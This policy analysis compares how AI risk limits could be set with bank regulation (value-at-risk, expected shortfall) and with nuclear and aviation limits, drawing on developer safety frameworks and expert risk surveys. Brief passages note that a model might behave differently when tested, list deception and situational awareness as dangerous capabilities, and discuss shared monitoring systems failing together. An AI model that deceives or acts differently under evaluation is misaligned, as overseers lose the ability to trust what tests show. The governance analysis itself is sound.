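Anthropic no longer promises to meet all these recommendations itself. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, says the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has a clear lead over its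 competitors and cannot yet make the strong argument, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to bring risk to an "acceptable level" when a model reaches a critical capability. The company weighs how effective its safeguards are, the history of similar incidents and, for misuse, what other public models can already do. It acknowledges that this assessment will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

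| Rule or policy | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
| EU AI Act | In words | In words |
| OpenAI's own policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Risk "sufficiently" minimised |
| Anthropic | In words | In words |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm" | "Acceptable level" |

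Other developers follow the same pattern. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and most of them set capability thresholds. According to GovAI, company policies served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Bank regulators similarly built their 1996 rule on models that banks already used.

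AI companies change their policies much faster than regulators change bank rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The Basel Committee took seven years to get from its first proposal of expected shortfall to the revised framework. Faster revision lets a company correct a bad threshold or abandon an inconvenient one within weeks.

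### Numerical limits in other industries

Several industries already set numerical limits on rare disasters. Koessler and colleagues report that under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. The nuclear figures come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines.

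The four industries rely on numerical limits to different degrees. Britain's nuclear regulator relies on them less than on the principle that operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and it judges each plant's safety case individually. Medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects, so they may accept serious harm from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a painkiller. Food regulators set maximum amounts of pesticide residue, which inspectors can measure directly.

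Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies in all four industries commonly define the acceptable risk and require companies to prove that they meet it. Regulators then inspect them repeatedly. AI companies mostly set their own limits and judged for themselves whether they had met them. That comparison predates SB 53, but AI companies still largely choose the acceptable level of risk. Anthropic's "strong argument" resembles a British nuclear safety case, except that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough.

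Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release.

Industries that do set numerical risk limits set very different ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. British regulators considered a yearly chance of one in a million acceptable for transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators considered one in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but it is hard to attribute a thousandfold gap to engineering alone.

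The OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held a workshop where nuclear and aviation specialists discussed risk limits with AI companies and researchers. The OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that participants doubted AI could soon have limits like those in nuclear power and aviation, because the technology keeps changing, has many uses and offers few past incidents to learn from. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

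### Limiting the severity of the worst cases

A limit on the probability of a single level of harm would have the same gap as value-at-risk. This is an inference from the definitions; Koessler and colleagues do not make this argument. Suppose a regulator allowed each AI model at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. The table shows three hypothetical models, each able to cause only one kind of incident, and the 99.9% expected shortfall of each in deaths.

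| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an incident | 100 | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Chance per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Within the limit? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | 10 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

All three models comply, although B's incident would kill 10,000 times as many people as A's. Expected shortfall shows the difference because it averages deaths over the worst 0.1% of outcomes. B's incident occurs in a tenth of those outcomes, so its average is 100,000 deaths.

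But expected shortfall also makes C, which could kill everyone, look slightly safer than B. An average treats a tiny chance of extinction as equal to a larger chance of a smaller disaster. Many people would reject that comparison, because humanity could recover from B's disaster but not from C's.

Setting several limits at once would avoid this. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk threshold can consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity, and that regulators commonly set limits on deaths this way. B would fail if the regulator also capped the chance of more than 1,000 deaths at one in a million, and C would fail if it capped the chance of more than a billion deaths at one in a billion.

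Engineers draw such limits on an F/N diagram, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, so worse accidents must be rarer. The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of F over every value of N:

expected deaths = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

The slope therefore determines how much the worst accidents can add to expected deaths. If the limit on F is C/N, where C is a constant, each tenfold increase in severity can add about 2.3 × C, for a total of about 23 × C if an accident could kill up to 8 billion people. If the limit is C/N², the total cannot exceed 1.64 × C, however severe the worst accident. A regulator can choose a steeper line to restrict catastrophes more tightly than their average toll would justify.

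Limits of this kind also let a company set the same level for biological and cyber risks, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately may allow much more risk in one area than in the other. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. Regulators also would not need to prescribe particular safeguards, so companies could look for cheaper and better ones.

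The company would still have a reason to produce a low estimate, as banks do. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate the probability of each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon or releasing it. No assessor would then control the final figure. However, if there were five stages and each estimate were 20% too low, the combined estimate would be 67% too low, because the probabilities are multiplied together.

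### Borrowing the institutions of bank regulation

AI regulators could also borrow methods from banking for making companies act on a risk estimate. The most direct would be to require a developer to hold money in proportion to the risk that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims the developer did not intend.

A developer already funded mostly by shareholders could meet a bank-style capital requirement without changing anything, so a regulator would probably have to require AI developers to hold a reserve of safe assets instead. Suppose the required reserve were $2 billion for a model that outsiders could examine thoroughly and $10 billion for one they could not. If the reserve earned 10 percentage points a year less than investors expected to earn elsewhere, the larger reserve would cost the developer $800 million a year more than the smaller one.

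The best argument for such a reserve is the incentive it creates, since no plausible amount could compensate for millions of deaths. A reserve costs the company money from the start, while liability and fines apply only after something has gone wrong, when the company may be unable to pay. Investors would see the cost in the company's accounts, and its safety researchers could show that their work saved money. The regulator would need a measure of misalignment that the developer could not easily manipulate, so independent researchers would have to produce or check it.

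*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, borrows a different part of the post-2008 reforms. Macro-prudential rules are meant to protect the whole financial system, because many banks can get into trouble at once even if each looks safe alone. The paper applies this approach to the AI systems that developers use internally for research, testing and production.

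An example shows why the whole industry matters. Suppose five developers each have a monitoring system with a 2% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is about three in a billion. If all five use the same system and it has a hidden flaw, the chance could be 2%. A regulator that reviewed each company separately would see 2% in both cases.

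Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count only the risk they add to what their competitors already create, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Google DeepMind considers how capable and well protected other public models are. Anthropic may also use such comparisons, but if they play a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

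The *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposal has two layers. In the first, developers and others would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to specialists, such as biosecurity or cybersecurity experts, who could prepare a defence. This is meant to close the gap between discovering a risk and acting on it.

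The second layer would adjust safeguards automatically, using measures called "Effective Compute-at-Risk", "Cumulative Red-Team Hours" and an "Alignment Robustness Score". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. A developer that increased its models' capabilities faster would have to strengthen its safeguards, much as a bank with more risk-weighted assets needs more capital.

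This design is appealing because everyone would agree on the response before a crisis, when companies have less reason to argue for exceptions. It also doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The first measure's name resembles value-at-risk, but none of the three measures is a probability or an amount of harm. Someone would still have to decide how many hours of red-teaming make up for a given increase in computing power.

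### Keeping capability thresholds and scenarios

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds useful but would not yet let them determine whether a company releases a model. Estimates of AI risk rest mostly on risk models and expert judgement because there are few past incidents. Researchers also do not fully understand why AI systems fail. Companies know what their AI models can do, but governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the information. David Rowe argued that banks should study scenarios instead of fitting curves to extremes they have never seen, and his argument applies at least as strongly to AI.

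A capability threshold avoids much of this uncertainty because testers can try to observe the capability before the harm occurs. Participants in the OECD workshop pointed out that governments and other outsiders can run these tests too. A company can also apply the threshold cautiously in doubtful cases without knowing the probability of an attack. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

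OpenAI applied such a threshold to its model Astra. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company said stronger safeguards were needed.

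OpenAI reached this decision within two weeks, without anyone having to agree on the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. If a model reached the Critical level, the 2025 policy also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran its own assessment and chose the safeguards. On the day of the first announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also changing the policy.

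Capabilities can also be hard to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

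Anthropic then rewrote that threshold in February and revised it in April and July. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The July revision excluded cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

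Tests can also miss some of a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats a one-off test result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Both are safety margins, like the multiplier of three in the 1996 banking rule, and neither company has published a calculation showing how large the margin should be.

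Supporters of capability thresholds can accept these problems and still prefer thresholds to probabilities that nobody can check. Thresholds can also apply to more than one company. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a post in which OpenAI called for thresholds shared by all leading developers, each of which would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past one. OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but like computing power, it is a poor guide to what a model could do if misused. OpenAI did not settle where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

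## Which lessons hold for AI, and where the comparison fails

Suppose an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people and does no other harm. Its 99% value-at-risk (VaR) is zero, because nobody dies in at least 99% of years. Its 99% expected shortfall (ES) is 10,000 deaths. The worst 1% of years consists of the 0.01% in which a million people die and another 0.99% in which nobody does, so the average is:

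ES = (0.0001 × 1,000,000) / 0.01 = 10,000

ES therefore registers a catastrophe that VaR misses completely. But the top of the fraction is just the expected number of deaths per year, which is 100. For any single catastrophe with a yearly probability p and a death toll S, as long as p is no larger than 1 − c:

ES(c) = p × S / (1 − c)

At a given confidence level, expected shortfall (ES) is expected deaths multiplied by a constant, which is 100 at the 99% level and 40 at 97.5%. If two experts disagree tenfold about the probability, their ES figures also differ tenfold.

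| Estimated chance per year | Expected deaths per year | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

In the last row, the catastrophe is likely enough to fill the whole tail, so VaR and ES both equal its full size. The rescaling follows from the definition of ES and is not a published finding about AI. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), which sets out both measures for use on AI, notes that ES can give "a clearer picture of catastrophic outcomes". In this example, ES does so only if the estimated probability of the catastrophe is roughly correct.

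A regulator could limit expected harm instead of harm in the tail. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for dividing a risk budget among the components of an AI system, defines risk as expected harm. But a limit on ES has the advantage that it can penalise a change that makes a catastrophe more likely, even when a limit on expected harm would reward it. Suppose the example system also kills 200 people in ordinary accidents every year, and its developer finds a change that prevents the accidents but doubles the chance of the catastrophe. Expected deaths fall from 300 to 200 a year, while the 99% ES rises from about 10,200 to 20,000.

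### Learning from years without a disaster

A bank gets about 250 new results a year. To show with 95% confidence that some loss happens on fewer than 1% of days, it needs 299 days without one, or a little over a trading year. The number of event-free periods n needed to rule out a risk p follows from:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 system-years without an event. A hundred independent systems would need 300 years to accumulate them, but developers replace their models far sooner. Running a million copies of one model doesn't help if a shared flaw would make them all fail together. At the same confidence level, ten event-free system-years can rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%.

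Banks have the same problem with their worst losses, and UBS's data did not reveal the danger in its mortgage securities. But supervisors can at least check a bank's forecasts of ordinary losses against daily results. Catastrophic AI risk is much more like the risk in those securities than the everyday risk on a currency desk.

Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which could reveal how often individual steps towards a disaster occur. If a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, each fails at most one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the combined risk is at most one in 10,000 per attempt. A tester could establish this with 95% confidence by running 42 trials of each safeguard, 168 in all, without a failure. But the failures may not be independent, since an attacker who can get past the first safeguard may well know how to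 get past the others.

### Reserves, attackers and tests

A bank with enough capital can pay for its losses and keep operating. A reserve equal to ES would not cover the example system's losses in a catastrophe, even if money could make up for deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or $8.3 million per death. At that rate, the system's ES is $83 billion and its catastrophe would cost $8.3 trillion. The reserve would sit unused in nearly every year and cover 1% of the cost in the year of the catastrophe, so its only real use would be as an incentive.

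Most of the victims would also have no stake in the developer. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) lists harm to society as one of four traits that distinguish AI risk, along with rapid change, malicious actors and the breadth of possible harms. The commentary still describes finance as a useful model for dealing with rapid change, because a trading firm can lose millions in seconds, while the technology in nuclear plants changes slowly.

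The comparison fits malicious actors less well because attackers, unlike market crashes, can look for weaknesses and keep trying until a safeguard fails. The failure rate among ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to the risk from attackers. An AI model might also behave differently when tested, whereas a bank's portfolio does not react to measurement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists deception and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) under dangerous capabilities, a category that experts rated among the most severe AI risks.

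### How far apart current estimates are

With so little past experience, researchers estimate AI risk from models and expert judgement. Righetti studied attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people able to do this by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic and the likely death toll. He estimated how the result would change if AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack. The table gives his central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets, and the median answers from six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work.

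| | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without this AI help | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Righetti, with it | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, without it | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Reviewers, with it | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

These figures assume that nobody adds safeguards. The central estimates are close, but the top of Righetti's range for expected deaths with AI help is about 250 times the bottom.

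The estimates also show how awkward VaR would be here. A 99% VaR leaves out any epidemic with less than a 1% chance of happening. Righetti's chance with AI help is 1.05% before rounding, so VaR would be about 100,000 deaths if his range of 100,000 to 10 million describes how epidemics vary in size. On the reviewers' 0.6%, it would be zero. ES would be about 1.4 million deaths on his central figures and 800,000 on theirs, which better reflects how close the estimates are.

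*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to a memo on the study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that surveys experts about future risks, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. One test result was therefore enough to replace the median expert's 0.3% estimate with the 1.5% one, a fivefold increase.

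Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattack risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per attack. For one type of ransomware attack, they compared estimates from nine human experts with estimates from AI language models playing the part of experts. The probability estimates were roughly the same, but the AI estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If three quantities were all 70% lower, the product would be 97% lower. In the full model, the estimated increase in risk from AI was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the AI estimates.

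The tails of the human estimates also grew heavier as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and the average lay above the middle half of outcomes. A few very bad possibilities therefore accounted for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues did not model the extreme tail separately, which they list as a limitation, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Surveys of larger catastrophes vary even more, partly because their questions differ. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In an older project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.

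| Survey | Harm caused by AI | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable social damage, from dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with practical mitigations |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of people killed | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of people killed | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
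| Forecasting Research Institute, older project | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% among sceptics, 20% among the concerned |

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for their first figure. The interval reflects uncertainty about the average expert's opinion. They caution that the figure summarises beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

In the last row, the two sides' answers to the same question differ by a factor of more than 160. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that neither side moved substantially towards the other during the project. Resolving the most important short-term disagreement they identified would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. ES figures calculated from the two answers would differ by more than a hundredfold.

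If a bank's estimate of expected shortfall is 10% too low, it holds about 10% too little capital against the risks it models. But an AI developer has to decide whether or not to release a model, and when risk estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, some will often be above the limit and others below it.

### Stating severity as well as probability

Some lessons from banking may still apply to AI despite these differences. Applying them is an inference from the banking record, although several AI researchers have made similar recommendations on other grounds.

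Like VaR, a limit on the chance of "a catastrophe" would not account for its severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for explicit estimates of both the probability and the magnitude of harm, and scored one developer's risk-modelling methodology at 9%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative despite the uncertainty, so that people can tell when they are approaching one.

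Multiplying a severity figure by a guessed probability produces another guess, which may look more scientific than it is. This rules out a strict numerical limit for now, but the lesson still holds because a regulator can use severity without a probability, by demanding stronger safeguards for capabilities with a larger plausible death toll. Relative estimates may also be useful when absolute ones are not. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median estimate of yearly risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if AI companies and DNA suppliers also adopted safeguards. Experts could be wrong about both figures and still be right that the safeguards would reduce the risk.

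Severity also needs to be defined carefully. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths and $100 billion of losses in the same category, and acknowledge that their categories may not be equivalent across types of harm. At Righetti's rate of $8.3 million per death, a million deaths are more than 80 times as bad as $100 billion of losses.

### Calibrating to the old level

The Basel Committee chose a confidence level at which expected shortfall roughly matched the old value-at-risk, so the change of measure did little to raise the capital banks had to hold. An AI company could similarly replace its capability thresholds with a risk threshold that all its current models meet, which would make its policy look more rigorous without changing what it permits.

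Comparisons with existing risk can be worse, because the baseline moves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. It warns that total risk could then rise without anyone noticing. If each model may be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, with every release within the limit. Koessler and colleagues want increases stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

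Regulators still have good reason to start at the old level. Companies are more likely to accept a limit they can already meet, and that limit may stop a later model. If today's riskiest model is expected to cause 100 deaths a year and the regulator sets the limit there, no company has to change anything at first, but a successor with the same chance of a catastrophe and ten times the death toll would exceed it. This works only if the regulator sets the limit in absolute terms and doesn't move it. Europe's multiplier for banks, by contrast, falls whenever the new measure rises.

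### Charging for what nobody can measure

Banks must hold extra capital for risks with too few observed prices to model. Similarly, AI developers could be required to tighten safeguards or slow a release when tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, so that they would have no advantage in avoiding tests.

The comparison is weakest for dangers that nobody has thought of. A bank knows it owns a bond even if it can't find prices for it, but nobody has a complete inventory of possible AI disasters. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes many AI risks as "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts", so analysts can't assign them probabilities. The paper proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and an independent group estimate their likelihood and damage, as an insurer would. This would add to the inventory, but some dangers would still be missing from it.

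*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a statistical method for certifying a system for release once the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is low enough. The method needs one rule for deciding whether an output is a failure and another for deciding whether testers have seen that kind of failure before.

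If a tester finds no new kind of failure in 3,000 fresh, representative outputs, the tester can certify with 95% confidence that fewer than about one output in 1,000 would contain one. A service that produces a million outputs a day could still have nearly 1,000 such failures in that time. The test also works only if someone can recognise a failure on sight and the sampled outputs resemble those from real use, including use by attackers.

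A regulator can charge for known gaps in the evidence, but it must use judgement to set a margin for unforeseen risks, as regulators did with the multiplier of three in 1996. Banks opposed both that multiplier and the later charge for non-modellable risk factors, and AI developers would probably oppose a charge too.

### A fallback without the developer's model

Before 2008, supervisors hesitated to withdraw approval from a bank's poor model because the standard formula was too crude to replace it. AI regulators might avoid this problem by setting default safeguards for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer that wanted lighter safeguards would have to produce convincing evidence that they were enough. If the evidence was unconvincing, the defaults would apply, and nobody would need to agree on a probability.

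Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but it is easy to measure, and Koessler and colleagues point out that developers can forecast it early. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that companies may game thresholds and definitions to escape regulation. For example, a developer could stop training just below the threshold.

The bank formula has similar flaws, but it at least weights assets differently and produces an amount of capital. No accepted formula converts computing power into a required level of safeguards. The lesson therefore holds in a limited form. Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide who has to supply evidence, but they should not conclude that a model below the threshold is safe.

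### Outside checks

JPMorgan adopted a risk model that halved its reported VaR just before the positions it measured lost billions, and other banks reported risk less accurately when they were short of capital. AI developers have a similar incentive to understate risk, so Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to make their own risk estimates to check a company's. AI Frontiers recommends two independent teams, an internal audit group and an outside one, because their skills are often complementary.

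Replacing a developer's estimate with an outsider's would remove a conflict of interest, but it would not make the probability much easier to know. Independent experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists, and people concerned about AI risk and sceptics still disagreed widely after structured debate.

The case for outsiders is stronger when they test capabilities. Righetti defines his threshold for laboratory help partly by whether, in a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Two people whose estimates of the chance of an attack differ a hundredfold could still agree on the trial's result. Murray and colleagues caution that such studies are expensive, sometimes impossible (for example, when the attackers are elite government hackers), and limited to existing systems. Even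 so, independent testing is the lesson that depends least on estimates of catastrophic risk.

### Pressure from rival jurisdictions

The European Union twice postponed its bank rules, then offset their cost for some banks, largely because the United States had not acted. AI developers are under similar pressure. Saeri and colleagues observe that a company that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. The experts they surveyed gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 7% with practical mitigations. Most current legislation works within single countries, so it does little to address this problem.

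Governments might nevertheless act alone on AI, because they see it as a matter of national security as well as commerce. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed two days earlier, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

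This is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but an export control limits who may use a model, not how much risk its developer may create. A lasting limit on risk would still impose costs that foreign competitors might avoid. If an AI limit due in 2027 slipped by five years, as full application of the European bank rules may, it would not take effect until 2032. Experts see a 1% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly.
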